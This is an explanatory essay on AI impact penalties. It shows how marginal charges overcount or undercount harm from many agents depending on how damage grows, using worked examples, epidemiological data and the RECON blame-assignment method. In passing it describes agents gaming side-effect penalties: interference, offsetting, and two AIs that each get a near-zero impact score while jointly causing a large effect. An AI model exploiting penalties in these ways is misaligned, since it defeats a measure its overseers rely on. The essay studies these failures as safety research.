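# How the shape of collective damage makes marginal impact penalties undercount or overcount the harm of many AI agents

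## What a marginal impact penalty charges an agent for

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's objective to discourage the agent from changing the world more than its task requires. An agent here is any program or robot that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The original proposals dealt mostly with one agent at a time and penalized it for the difference between the world as it turns out and the world as it would have been if that agent had done nothing. When many agents contribute to the same harm, such as a polluted river or an overloaded network, the differences they make individually may not add up to the total harm. The size of the gap depends on how damage grows as activity increases.

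### Why designers penalise impact

A stated goal leaves out nearly everything else that its author cares about. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives examples such as filtering the spam in an email account or curing one person's cancer. A weak system will probably do these jobs as intended, but a very powerful one could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or end the cancer by killing every cell in the patient's body. Designers could add the missing conditions to the goal, but the list would have to grow with the system's power. The paper instead proposes keeping the agent's effects small, whatever those effects might be. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who works on impact penalties, described this approach on the podcast AXRP (2021) as "minimalistic value alignment", since human values are complicated and a rough rule against large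 effects may be easier to capture than all of them.

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's objective as

U = u − μR

Here U is the quantity the agent tries to maximise. u scores the task itself, for example the share of spam the agent catches. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper limit that the agent can easily get close to, because otherwise an enormous gain in u could outweigh an enormous penalty. R is the penalty, which rises with the agent's impact and has no upper limit. Each extra unit of R cancels out μ units of task score.

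Choosing μ is difficult because the agent does nothing if it is too high, and the penalty fails to prevent the harm if it is too low. The obvious procedure is to start with a very high μ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might take a million small steps while the agent still does nothing, then skip the whole safe range with the next step and end up in the dangerous one.

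Later work keeps this structure but changes the notation. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans) writes it as the specified reward minus λ times a deviation from a comparison state, and the review *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) writes it as V − μP. The proposals differ more in what they count as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and measuring how much switching on the AI shifts their probabilities. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures how many situations become harder for the agent to reach.

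These measures stand in for harm, sometimes poorly. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may then favour a reaction that makes a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that makes a larger amount of harmless waste. Even if a designer had a measure R that captured the harm exactly, the difficulty with many agents would remain, because it comes from the choice of comparison world.

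### The comparison world, or baseline

Researchers call the comparison world the baseline. Lindner and colleagues discuss a household robot that must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, wind may knock over a vase inside. We can add a person who stays at home and eats the last plate of sushi while the robot is out.

A **starting-state baseline** is the house as it was when the robot began, with the vase upright and the sushi on the plate. The penalty applies if the vase breaks, as the robot's designer would want. It also applies if the person eats the sushi, even though the robot had no part in that, so the robot has a reason to take the plate away from the person before leaving. Krakovna and colleagues found this behaviour, which they call interference, in a small simulated restaurant, where agents with a starting-state penalty moved a sushi dish off a conveyor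 belt before it could reach a hungry customer.

An **inaction baseline** is the house as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since it began. Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar baseline, the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. The person eats the sushi in the inaction baseline too, so the robot isn't penalized for it. The door stays shut in the baseline and the vase survives, so the robot is penalized if the vase breaks, and it can avoid the penalty by closing the door behind it. But if the robot's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the robot can reduce its penalty by smashing the vase after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

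A **stepwise inaction baseline** keeps everything the robot has done so far and replaces only its latest action with doing nothing. The robot is penalized for each action once, when it takes it, and undoing the action later doesn't reduce the penalty. To catch delayed effects, the designer has to simulate both versions forward in time. In the shopping case, the robot is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door, because in the simulation it does nothing further and the wind comes in. The penalty remains even if the robot then closes the door. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither form of inaction baseline is satisfactory, since the stepwise form removes good offsetting along with bad, while the other permits both. They add that doing nothing is not always safe, for example when an agent is driving a car on a highway.

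The treatment of the sushi matters most for a population of agents. Krakovna and colleagues consider it a merit of the inaction baseline that the agent isn't penalized for changes it did not cause, since these also happen when the agent does nothing. That is sensible when the other party is a person having lunch. But if a second robot, and then a thousand more, took the person's place, each robot's baseline would switch off that robot and normally leave all the others running, so it would already include whatever damage the others do.

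Others might behave differently if one agent were missing. For example, Armstrong and Levinstein note that people who saw their AI fail to start would probably try turning it on again. The definitions that follow exclude such reactions by holding everyone else's behaviour fixed.

### Three ways to measure one agent's part

Suppose ten delivery robots serve a street, and each can save time by cutting across a shared lawn. Robot i's activity, xᵢ, is the number of times it crosses, and X is the combined activity of all ten robots. The aggregate damage function D(X) gives the total harm from that activity, such as the cost of repairing the lawn, with D(0) = 0. There are three natural ways to measure how much of that harm robot i does.

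Its *marginal harm* is the harm with everyone acting minus the harm with robot i removed and the others unchanged:

Mᵢ = D(X) − D(X − xᵢ)

Its *average share* is the total harm divided among the robots in proportion to their activity:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ / X) · D(X)

Its *isolated harm* is what it would cause if no other robot crossed at all:

Iᵢ = D(xᵢ)

If every crossing added the same damage, the three would be equal. On real lawns, the damage each crossing adds can depend on how many came before. Firm turf may recover from a single crossing but wear out under repeated ones, while waterlogged turf may be so badly damaged by the first few crossings that the tenth adds little. The figures below are invented, and each robot crosses once.

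| | Firm lawn | Waterlogged lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one crossing | £1 | £40 |
| Damage from nine crossings | £81 | £99 |
| Damage from ten crossings | £100 | £100 |
| Marginal harm of each robot | £19 | £1 |
| Average share of each robot | £10 | £10 |
| Isolated harm of each robot | £1 | £40 |
| Sum of the ten marginal harms | £190 | £10 |

The shape of D decides which of the three measures is largest.

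A *marginal impact penalty* puts the marginal harm in the place of R. Robot i then maximises

Uᵢ = uᵢ − μ[D(X) − D(X − xᵢ)]

An accurate inaction baseline charges a robot for its marginal harm whenever the other robots carry on as before. Designers chose that baseline for a single agent, without setting out to favor marginal harm over the other two measures.

### The warning about many low-impact AIs

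Armstrong and Levinstein list among the known issues at the end of their paper the risk that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact through their individual decisions, even though no single AI does. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence or outputs of the others, which they call a patch that leaves open whether further problems exist.

An earlier example in the same paper produces this effect on purpose. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it if given the right x- and y-coordinates. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, since deflecting an asteroid is a very large impact. So the designers build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and assesses her impact only in worlds where Bob is off. The laser misses in those worlds whatever she does, so her impact is close to zero. Bob reasons the same way about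 the y-coordinate. Both therefore supply their coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid.

Alice and Bob each have an isolated impact of about zero when the baseline switches off both agents. If the baseline instead switches off only the agent being measured, each would have a marginal impact equal to the entire deflection, because removing either one makes the laser miss.

Research on side effects was slow to consider multiple agents. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes existing work as focused on a single agent's actions and lists multi-agent settings among the open problems. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses cooperating robots that cause negligible side effects, or none, when each runs its policy alone, but cause side effects when they act together. The robots receive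 a joint penalty, which someone must then divide among them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines general terms for the problem. A policy is "safe in isolation" if a system made of that policy alone is safe on every input. A property is compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system does, and low impact, by Armstrong and Levinstein's own account, is not compositional.

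### Side-effect penalties in 2026

The general form of the penalty is still in use. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), a set of overseers, which may be smaller models or simple rules, scores each action a stronger agent proposes. The system adds up how far these scores depart from the scores of a conservative default, such as doing nothing, and picks the action with the highest utility minus λ times that sum. It raises λ after bad outcomes and lowers it after safe ones, which partly addresses the old problem of setting μ.

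*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by evaluating finished systems. On 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) recorded violations in 15.2 per cent of runs across 11 models. Coding agents in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) averaged over 95.1 per cent accuracy on their tasks but finished only 37.0 per cent of them without causing unintended harm. The benchmark deliberately selects tasks where such harm is likely, so the 37.0 per cent figure does not estimate how often harm occurs in everyday use.

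Developers who train against side effects often target particular acts. OpenAI rewarded a coding model during training for leaving a user's conflicting edits alone, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an agent takes an action that a rule can identify as bad, such as running a destructive command. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small model trained this way committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for the same model trained on task success alone. Both versions had very low task success rates, which were statistically equal. When Li and Shi removed the task reward and kept the penalty, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

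A fixed charge for a listed act needs no baseline and does not vary with what other agents do. But it covers only the harms somebody thought to list, and it stays the same even if the tenth crossing of a lawn does more damage than the first.

The 2026 methods and tests just described score one agent at a time, but people increasingly run their agents side by side. *Worse Together* (2026) gives examples of systems that different users and their agents share, such as computing clusters and merge queues, where code changes wait to be combined. One agent's job in these systems can delay everyone else's.

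### Adding up and holding back

The agents' penalties can total much more or much less than the harm they cause together. On the firm lawn the robots pay a total of £190 for £100 of damage, and on the waterlogged lawn they pay £10 for the same amount of damage. Anyone who uses the penalties to estimate the total damage, or hopes to fund repairs from them, will be badly wrong on both lawns.

Whether the charges restrain the robots by the right amount is a separate matter. The right amount of crossing maximises the total benefit of the time saved minus the total harm to the lawn. A robot deciding whether to cross compares what it would pay if it crossed with what it would pay if it went round, so any part of the charge that it owes either way does not affect the decision. Under the starting-state baseline, for example, each robot on the firm lawn pays for all the damage since the beginning,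 which comes to £100 each and £1,000 in total. If one robot goes round, its own bill drops to £81, so it saves £19. It would save the same amount under the inaction baseline, where the bills total £190. Provided that no robot can stop its neighbours from crossing, the two rules give each robot the same reason to stay off the grass, although they collect very different sums.

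## How the damage curve sets the gap between marginal and average harm

The repair bills for the firm lawn follow D(X) = X², so each crossing does more damage than the one before. The marginal harms sum to more than the total damage on any lawn like that, and to less than the total where each crossing does less damage than the one before.

### Convex and concave damage

Convex damage grows faster as activity rises, and concave damage grows more slowly. On a graph a convex curve bends upwards, so a straight line joining two points on it never passes below the curve. Draw such a line from the origin, where there is no activity and no damage, to the point for the current activity X and its damage D(X). Damage rises in proportion to activity along this line. At X − xᵢ, the activity left once agent i has gone, the line has a height of (1 − xᵢ/X) · D(X), and the curve can be no higher:

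D(X − xᵢ) ≤ (1 − xᵢ/X) · D(X)

Subtracting both sides from D(X) gives

Mᵢ = D(X) − D(X − xᵢ) ≥ (xᵢ/X) · D(X) = Aᵢ

So each agent's marginal harm is at least as large as its average share. Since the average shares add up to D(X), the marginal harms add up to at least D(X). If the damage is concave, the line runs below the curve and the inequality reverses, so the marginal harms add up to at most D(X). They add up to exactly D(X) for every possible set of agents only if the curve is a straight line.

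The same line also settles the isolated harm. At xᵢ its height is (xᵢ/X) · D(X), the average share again, and a convex curve lies on or below it. This gives a complete ordering:

- Convex damage: Iᵢ ≤ Aᵢ ≤ Mᵢ
- Concave damage: Mᵢ ≤ Aᵢ ≤ Iᵢ

The result holds even if some robots cross more often than others. It requires that a crossing does the same damage whichever robot makes it, and that the curve bends the same way from zero to X.

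### Damage elasticity

The inequalities give the direction of the error but not its size. For an agent that accounts for a small part of the activity, the marginal harm is roughly its own activity times the slope of the curve, xᵢ · D′(X). Summed over all the agents this is X · D′(X), so

(sum of marginal harms) / (total harm) ≈ X · D′(X) / D(X)

The right-hand side is the damage elasticity, the percentage by which damage rises when activity rises by one per cent. If one per cent more activity brings two per cent more damage, the penalties on a crowd of small agents will add up to about twice the harm the crowd causes, and if it brings half a per cent more, they will add up to about half.

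On a power curve, D(X) = cXᵏ, the slope is ckXᵏ⁻¹ and the elasticity is k at every level of activity. The constant c cancels, so the elasticity is the same whether the designer measures damage in pounds or pence.

Ten robots are too few for the approximation to be exact. With n equal agents on a power curve, the exact ratio of marginal to average harm is n[1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ]. For k = 2 this simplifies to 2 − 1/n, which is 1.9 for ten robots and 1.99 for a hundred. A square-root curve (k = ½) is concave, though it levels off more gently than the curve for the waterlogged lawn. If ten crossings still cost £100, nine cost £94.87, so each robot's marginal harm is about £5.10 and the ten together pay about £51.

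| Ten equal robots, £100 of damage | D = X² | Square-root curve |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal harm of each | £19 | £5.1 |
| Sum of marginal harms | £190 | £51 |
| Isolated harm of each | £1 | £31.6 |
| Sum of isolated harms | £10 | £316 |

### Testing one agent alone

A developer who tests a single agent in an empty copy of its environment measures its isolated harm. As the table shows, this errs in the opposite direction from measuring how much the damage falls when one agent is removed from the group. Suppose the developer approves any robot that does less than £10 of damage. On the squared curve, a robot passes because it does £1 of damage alone, but when ten robots work together, each adds £19. On the square-root curve, a robot fails because it does £31.60 of damage alone, although it would add only £5.10 as one of ten.

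On a power curve, the isolated test is also wrong by a factor that grows without limit as the population grows. The isolated harms of n equal agents sum to n¹⁻ᵏ times the total damage. For a thousand robots, that is one thousandth of the damage on the squared curve and almost 32 times the damage on the square-root curve. The marginal harms measured by a removal test sum to about k times the total however many robots there are, which is about twice the damage on the squared curve and half the damage on the square-root curve.

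Most of the side-effect benchmarks described earlier run one agent at a time, so their scores are closer to isolated harm than to marginal harm. Where damage is convex, a low score is weak evidence that a large deployment is safe. A policy that is "safe in isolation" (*Pandora's Toolbox*) can have an isolated harm of zero and still do a great deal of damage when many agents follow it.

### Charging agents one after another

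The removal test treats every robot as the last to arrive, and the isolated test treats every robot as the first, but only one robot can hold each position. Suppose the robots line up, and each pays for the damage it adds to what the robots ahead of it have already done. The first pays D(1), the second pays D(2) − D(1), the third pays D(3) − D(2), and so on. When these payments are added, every term except D(10) cancels, so the robots pay exactly £100 in total on any curve.

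On the squared curve, the bills run £1, £3, £5 and so on up to £19. On the square-root curve, they start at £31.62 and fall to £13.10, £10.05 and eventually £5.13. The drawback is that identical robots pay very different amounts for the same crossing. A robot gets the lowest bill by going first on the squared-curve lawn and last on the square-root lawn. If the robots all cross at about the same time, there is no natural order, and the designer has to invent one. Averaging each robot's bill over every possible order gives its Shapley share, which for identical robots is £10.

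A stepwise inaction baseline can produce sequential penalties without anybody intending it. Suppose the robots cross in turn. If the forward simulation for the third robot leaves out the seven still to come, that robot's penalty is D(3) − D(2). If the simulation includes them, the penalty is D(10) − D(9). A seemingly minor decision about what the simulator predicts therefore determines whether the penalties sum to the total damage.

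### S-shaped curves

Many kinds of damage start slowly, speed up and then level off. When people cut across a lawn, the first few crossings barely mark the grass, the next several wear it through, and later ones do little more damage because most of the grass is already gone. Expected damage can have the same shape when nobody knows exactly where a tipping point lies. Such a curve is convex up to its inflection point, where it is steepest, and concave beyond it.

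It is tempting to conclude that marginal charges overcount before the inflection point and undercount after it. But that puts the change in the wrong place. With n equal agents, the charges exceed the harm if

n[D(n) − D(n − 1)] > D(n)

which rearranges to

D(n)/n > D(n − 1)/(n − 1)

The charges overcount the harm if adding the last agent raised the average damage per agent, and undercount it if adding that agent lowered the average. They switch from overcounting to undercounting where average damage peaks.

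Average harm peaks after the inflection point. For small agents, the gap between the total charges and the harm is X · D′(X) − D(X), which starts at zero and changes at the rate X · D″(X). While the curve is convex, D″ is positive, so the overcount grows until the inflection point, where it is largest. It then shrinks, and an undercount can begin only after the gap returns to zero, at the peak of average harm.

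For example, the curve D(X) = 244X²/(X² + 144) again gives £100 of damage at ten crossings and never exceeds £244. Its inflection point is at about 6.9 crossings, but average damage per crossing peaks at 12.

| Robots | Total damage | Average per robot | Marginal harm of each | Sum of marginal harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | £61.9 | £8.8 | £13.1 | £92.0 |
| 10 | £100.0 | £10.0 | £12.2 | £121.6 |
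| 12 | £122.0 | £10.2 | £10.6 | £127.1 |
| 13 | £131.7 | £10.1 | £9.7 | £126.7 |
| 20 | £179.4 | £9.0 | £5.0 | £99.8 |

With ten robots on this lawn, an eleventh crossing would do less damage than the tenth, so the damage curve is already concave at that point. Yet the ten robots pay £121.60 for £100 of harm, and the robots continue to overpay until the thirteenth arrives.

A fixed cost can mislead the engineer in the other direction, into expecting overcounting when marginal penalties actually undercount the harm. Suppose the gardener charges £60 to come out at all, plus 40p times the square of the number of crossings. After the first, each crossing adds more to the bill than the one before, as in a case of overcounting. Ten crossings again cost £100 and nine cost £92.40, so each robot's marginal harm is £7.60 and the total is only £76. The penalties leave out the call-out fee because removing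 any single robot would not save it.

### Human activity in the background

People cross the lawn too. If they make B crossings, and go on making them whatever the robots do, the harm the robots cause together is

D(B + X) − D(B)

The earlier results still apply, but the relevant curve now begins at B instead of zero. This can change the size and direction of the error.

On the squared curve, 90 crossings by people would do £8,100 of damage. Ten more by robots bring the total to £10,000, so the robots together add £1,900. Each robot's marginal harm is £199, which comes to £1,990 for all ten, an overcount of about 5 per cent. The overcount was 90 per cent on an empty lawn. It is smaller here because the ten robots cover only a short stretch of the curve, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. Marginal charges are therefore fairly accurate while agents are a small part of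 the traffic, at least as a measure of what the agents add.

Marginal charges become less accurate as agents replace people. If robots made all hundred crossings, the lawn would still suffer £10,000 of damage and each robot's marginal harm would still be £199, but the charges would total £19,900. The overcount would rise from 5 per cent to 99 per cent because the robots would now cause the harm that people used to cause.

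On the S-shaped curve, background activity can turn an overcount into an undercount. Twelve robots on an empty lawn pay £127 for £122 of damage. If people make seven of the twelve crossings, those seven alone bring the damage just past the curve's inflection point. The five robots then add £60 of damage, but their marginal harms sum to only £53.

### Agents that do different things

A single curve is enough when every agent does the same kind of damage, but AI agents often do different kinds. One might delete a company's backups while another overwrites its database. The company could recover from either mistake alone, but together they destroy the data. Or two agents might leak the same password, in which case the second leak adds little harm. To cover these cases, let H(S) be the harm caused by a set of agents S.

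Harm is *supermodular* if the amount an agent adds never falls when other agents join the set, as with the backups and the database. It is *submodular* if that amount never rises, as with the password. These properties correspond to convexity and concavity for a single curve. Under sequential charging, the agents' bills sum to the total harm whatever their order. If harm is supermodular, each agent adds at least as much with everyone else present as it did in its place in the order, so the marginal harms sum to at least the total. Each agent also adds no more on its own than it did in its place, so the isolated harms sum to at most the total. For submodular harm, both inequalities are reversed.

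*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) works out the same structure for benefits. Each agent chooses which resources to work on, and j agents on one resource produce a value of w(j) times that resource's importance. The paper compares two ways to reward each agent, a marginal contribution, w(j) − w(j − 1), and an equal share, w(j)/j. If w is concave, the total value is submodular. The equal share is the only rule of this kind under which the rewards always sum to the total value.

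In one of their examples, vehicles attack targets and each attack succeeds with probability p, so a target attacked by j vehicles is destroyed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʲ. The same formula applies to harms, such as the chance that at least one of j agents corrupts a file, if the agents' mistakes are independent. If three agents each have a 50 per cent chance of corrupting the file, the overall risk is 87.5 per cent. Removing one agent lowers that risk by 12.5 percentage points, so the three marginal harms add up to only 37.5 of the 87.5 points.

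When agents affect many resources, the total harm is supermodular if damage is convex on every resource and submodular if it is concave on every resource. If damage is convex on some resources and concave on others, the total harm may be neither, and nothing general follows about the sum.

### Smoking and asbestos

Epidemiologists measured the same problem decades ago. *Asbestos exposure, cigarette smoking and death rates* (Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman, 1979) followed members of a North American insulation workers' union. It compared 8,220 men who had first worked with asbestos more than 20 years earlier to 73,763 men from a large cancer study. The comparison group had worked around dust, fumes or chemicals and had no more than a high school education. The table gives the age-adjusted death rates from lung cancer.

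| | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years |
|---|---|
| Neither smoking nor asbestos | 11.3 |
| Asbestos only | 58.4 |
| Smoking only | 122.6 |
| Both | 601.6 |

Here the two exposures stand in for two agents. If the exposures caused the differences between the groups, men with both exposures would have had a death rate of 58.4 without smoking, a fall of 90 per cent, and 122.6 without asbestos, a fall of 80 per cent. Epidemiologists call these percentages attributable fractions, the share of cases that would not have happened without the exposure. They sum to 170 per cent, although nobody can prevent more than 100 per cent of the deaths.

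Smoking and asbestos together cause 590.3 deaths per 100,000 man-years beyond the 11.3 that occur without either. Their marginal harms, 543.2 for smoking and 479.0 for asbestos, add up to 1,022.2, which is 431.9 too high. Their isolated harms, 111.3 and 47.1, add up to 158.4, which is 431.9 too low. With exactly two agents, these errors are always equal and opposite because M₁ + M₂ = 2H − (I₁ + I₂), where M is an agent's marginal harm, I is its isolated harm, and H is the joint harm. Armstrong and Levinstein's Alice and Bob, who can deflect the asteroid only together, are the extreme case, since their isolated impacts are zero and their marginal impacts count the deflection twice.

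In *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, Klebe, Leigh and colleagues (2019) break down the risk for a man exposed to both, which is about 53 times that of a man exposed to neither. Of those 53 units, 1 is the base risk, 10 come from smoking, 4 from asbestos and 38 from the interaction between them. Giving up smoking removes 10 + 38 and avoiding asbestos removes 4 + 38, so adding the two counts the 38 twice. Klebe and colleagues argue that nobody can divide the interaction between its two causes, biologically or by definition. If they are right, any rule that makes the shares add up to the total has to split those 38 units by convention.

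Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, illustrate this with an imagined group of a thousand people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, of whom 35 develop lung cancer. One would have developed it without either exposure, 9 develop it because of smoking alone, 4 because of asbestos alone, and 21 only because of the combination. Removing smoking prevents 30 cases, or 86 per cent. Removing asbestos prevents 25, or 71 per cent (the manuscript misprints this as 61). These add up to 55 prevented cases among 35 patients because the 21 are counted twice. Removing both hazards prevents 34.

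Researchers still disagree about whether the attributable fractions in a single model can add up to more than 100 per cent, a debate described in Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*. Those who accept such totals argue that several risk factors can contribute to the same case. This seems right as long as each fraction is read separately, as the effect of removing that one exposure. The sum does not describe the effect of any single change, because each fraction is calculated with the other exposures still present. The fraction for smoking, for example, describes a world without smoking in which people are still exposed to asbestos.

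The 1979 study found an unusually strong interaction. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (2015) pooled 17 studies and calculated a synergy index, which is the joint excess risk divided by the sum of the two separate excess risks, or, in this report's terms, the joint harm divided by the sum of the isolated harms. The index was 1.44 in case-control studies, which start from patients and look back at their exposures, and 1.11 in cohort studies, which follow exposed people forward. In the 1979 rates it is 3.7. For two causes, the sum of the marginal harms divided by the joint harm is 2 − 1/index, so the overcount is about 31 per cent in the case-control studies, 10 per cent in the cohort studies and 73 per cent in the 1979 rates.

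Klebe and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the evidence as a whole best fits a model in which the two risks multiply. They also describe a later study of 2,377 North American insulators by Markowitz and colleagues, in which the joint effect depended on whether the men had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The risks from asbestos and smoking roughly added together in men without asbestosis. In men with it, asbestosis alone multiplied the risk by 7.4 compared with unexposed non-smokers, smoking alone by 10.3, and the two together by 36.8. By the same arithmetic as before, the overcount is 11 per cent for men without asbestosis and 56 per cent for men with it. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* (2017) reports that a cohort of Quebec asbestos miners and millers showed no interaction even on the additive scale, in which case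 the two marginal harms should sum to about the joint harm.

The evidence therefore supports an overcount in most of these populations, but not 170 per cent as a general figure. Even for two well-studied causes of one disease, the gap varied with the population and the level of exposure. A designer who has much less data about a fleet of AI agents should expect to measure the gap for that fleet.

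### Comparing one removal with removing everyone

The measurement needs two kinds of trial. In the first, the operator removes each agent in turn, with all the others running, and records how much the harm falls. In the second, the operator removes all the agents at once. Dividing the sum of the reductions from the first kind of trial by the reduction from the second gives the ratio of the total marginal penalties to the total harm. Marginal penalties overcount the harm if the ratio is above 1 and undercount it if the ratio is below 1. For the ten robots, the ratio is 1.9 on the squared curve and 0.51 on the square-root curve. If the ten robots are identical, the operator can remove just one and multiply the reduction by ten.

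An operator may be reluctant to shut down every robot to measure their total harm, but removing only some of them is a poor substitute. On the lawn with the £60 call-out fee, removing one robot saves £7.60 and removing five saves £30, which is less than five times as much. This pattern is typical of convex damage and suggests that marginal penalties overcount the harm. But the £60 fee disappears only when the last robot leaves, and once it is included, the ratio of summed marginal harm to total harm is 0.76, which is an undercount.

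In a large population, the effect of a single agent may be too small to detect. The operator can instead remove a batch and scale the result, though this is less accurate. With a thousand robots on the squared curve, removing a hundred cuts the damage by 19 per cent, which gives a ratio of marginal to average harm of 1.9 instead of the true 1.999. The remaining robots must also keep to their usual routes. If they take over the missing robots' deliveries, the damage will hardly fall, and the operator will wrongly attribute this to the lawn instead of the change in the robots' behaviour.

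A ratio of 1 can still hide large errors. Pearce and Greenland describe two people exposed to the same two hazards. The first would fall ill from either hazard alone, and the second falls ill only from both. Removing one hazard saves only the second person, so each hazard has a marginal harm of one case. The two marginal harms sum to two cases, which is the correct total. But they sum to zero for the first person and two for the second, when each person is one case, and the total is correct only because these errors cancel. An operator whose agents cause several kinds of harm would need to measure a separate ratio for each kind and measure it again as the number of agents grows, since on an S-shaped curve a few more agents can turn an overcount into an undercount.

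## Saturating and overdetermined harm, where marginal penalties count too little

In the waterlogged lawn example, ten robots together paid £10 in penalties for £100 of damage. Marginal penalties fall short like this when a harm can happen only once, so a second cause adds nothing, or when the harm keeps growing but each contributor adds less than the one before.

### Harms that can happen only once

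Suppose the household robot leaves the front door open and a second robot leaves the back door open. Either draught alone is strong enough to knock over the vase and break it. In the first robot's inaction baseline, the front door is shut but the back door is still open, so the vase still breaks and the first robot's penalty is zero. The second robot's penalty is zero for the same reason, so the total penalty is zero even though the robots' actions broke the vase.

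The broken vase is an overdetermined harm because it would still occur if only one of the robots were removed. Larger groups can also cause overdetermined harm. If eight trawlers fish a stock that any six of them could wipe out, the stock still dies out when one boat is removed, so each boat's marginal harm is zero.

A marginal penalty can still count part of the harm if an agent causes the damage earlier than it would otherwise have happened. If the first robot's draught breaks the vase at ten o'clock and the second robot's would have broken it at eleven, the first robot's marginal harm is the loss of the vase for one hour.

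Often nobody knows in advance which agent will do the damage. Suppose 100 agents can read the same confidential file, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking it. A leak costs the file's owner £1 million, however many agents leak it. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent, so the expected harm is about £994,000. Removing one agent lowers that chance by only 0.0312 percentage points, which reduces the expected harm by £312, so each agent's marginal penalty is £312. The 100 agents together pay about £31,200, or 3 per cent of the expected harm.

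| Agents | Chance of a leak | Marginal harm of each | Sum of marginal harms | Sum as a share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | £50,000 | £50,000 | 100% |
| 10 | 40.1% | £31,500 | £315,000 | 79% |
| 20 | 64.2% | £18,900 | £377,000 | 59% |
| 50 | 92.3% | £4,050 | £202,000 | 22% |
| 100 | 99.4% | £312 | £31,200 | 3% |

The total penalty rises until there are about 20 agents and then falls, although the risk keeps rising. An operator who judged danger by the total penalty would think the system had become much safer as it grew from 20 agents to 100.

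If n agents each leak with probability p, one agent's marginal harm is the loss multiplied by p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that it leaks and no other agent does. Adding these chances across all n agents gives np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that exactly one agent leaks. The penalties therefore cover only the cases where a single agent leaks. With 100 agents, the chance of this is 3.1 per cent, and the chance that two or more leak is 96.3 per cent.

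The designer could instead charge agents after seeing what happens, but the average total would be the same. In about 96 cases out of 100, the file leaks and nobody pays, because at least two agents leaked it. In about three cases, a single agent leaks it and pays the full £1 million.

The calculation assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, but copies of one model may share a flaw and fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, either all 100 leak the file or none does. The chance of a leak is then only 5 per cent, but the marginal penalties sum to zero because removing one copy never changes whether the file leaks.

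### Harms that level off

The chance of a leak is itself a concave curve, and it levels off because it can't exceed 100 per cent. On any concave curve with a ceiling, the sum of the marginal harms eventually falls towards zero. A logarithmic curve is gentler, because it flattens but has no ceiling:

D(X) = β log(1 + αX)

Here β sets the size of the harm and α sets how early the curve starts to flatten. With α = 1 and each agent contributing one unit of activity, the marginal penalties add up to 74 per cent of the harm for two agents, 40 per cent for ten and 22 per cent for a hundred. The share keeps shrinking because the sum of the penalties approaches β while the harm goes on rising slowly. On the square-root curve, the share stays close to half.

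Pulkit Rustagi and Sandhya Saisubramanian use a logarithmic penalty in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*. Their robots first plan their own tasks separately. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty for the side effects of the combined plans, the RECON algorithm divides it among the robots, and the robots plan again. For each harmful feature, such as carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor, the monitor counts the robots that have it and applies the formula above. They chose a logarithm because some harms plateau. In a blocked corridor, for example, they consider the difference between ten robots and eleven negligible. With α = 1, the eleventh robot raises the penalty by 3.6 per cent.

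The logarithm fits less well with another of their assumptions, that a robot acting alone causes little or no harm. On a logarithmic curve, the first robot adds more harm than any later one. A curve that matched the assumption would stay near zero for one robot, jump at the second and flatten later, like the S-shaped curves discussed earlier. If two robots blocked a corridor, each one's marginal harm would then be almost the whole joint penalty, so marginal charges would overcount the harm.

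### How RECON assigns blame

RECON asks how much each robot could have reduced the joint penalty on its own. It considers only changes to features that matter for the side effect and that the robot controls. For example, it might imagine a warehouse robot in the same place with a smaller shelf. It then calculates

bᵢ = ½[R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′)]

Bᵢ = R(s) · bᵢ / Σbⱼ

R(s) is the joint penalty in the current state, and min R(s′) is the lowest joint penalty that robot i could have achieved. R* is the largest joint penalty possible in any state, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Bᵢ is the robot's final blame. The second line scales the blames so that they always sum to the joint penalty, so they cannot undercount it, whatever the shape of the damage curve.

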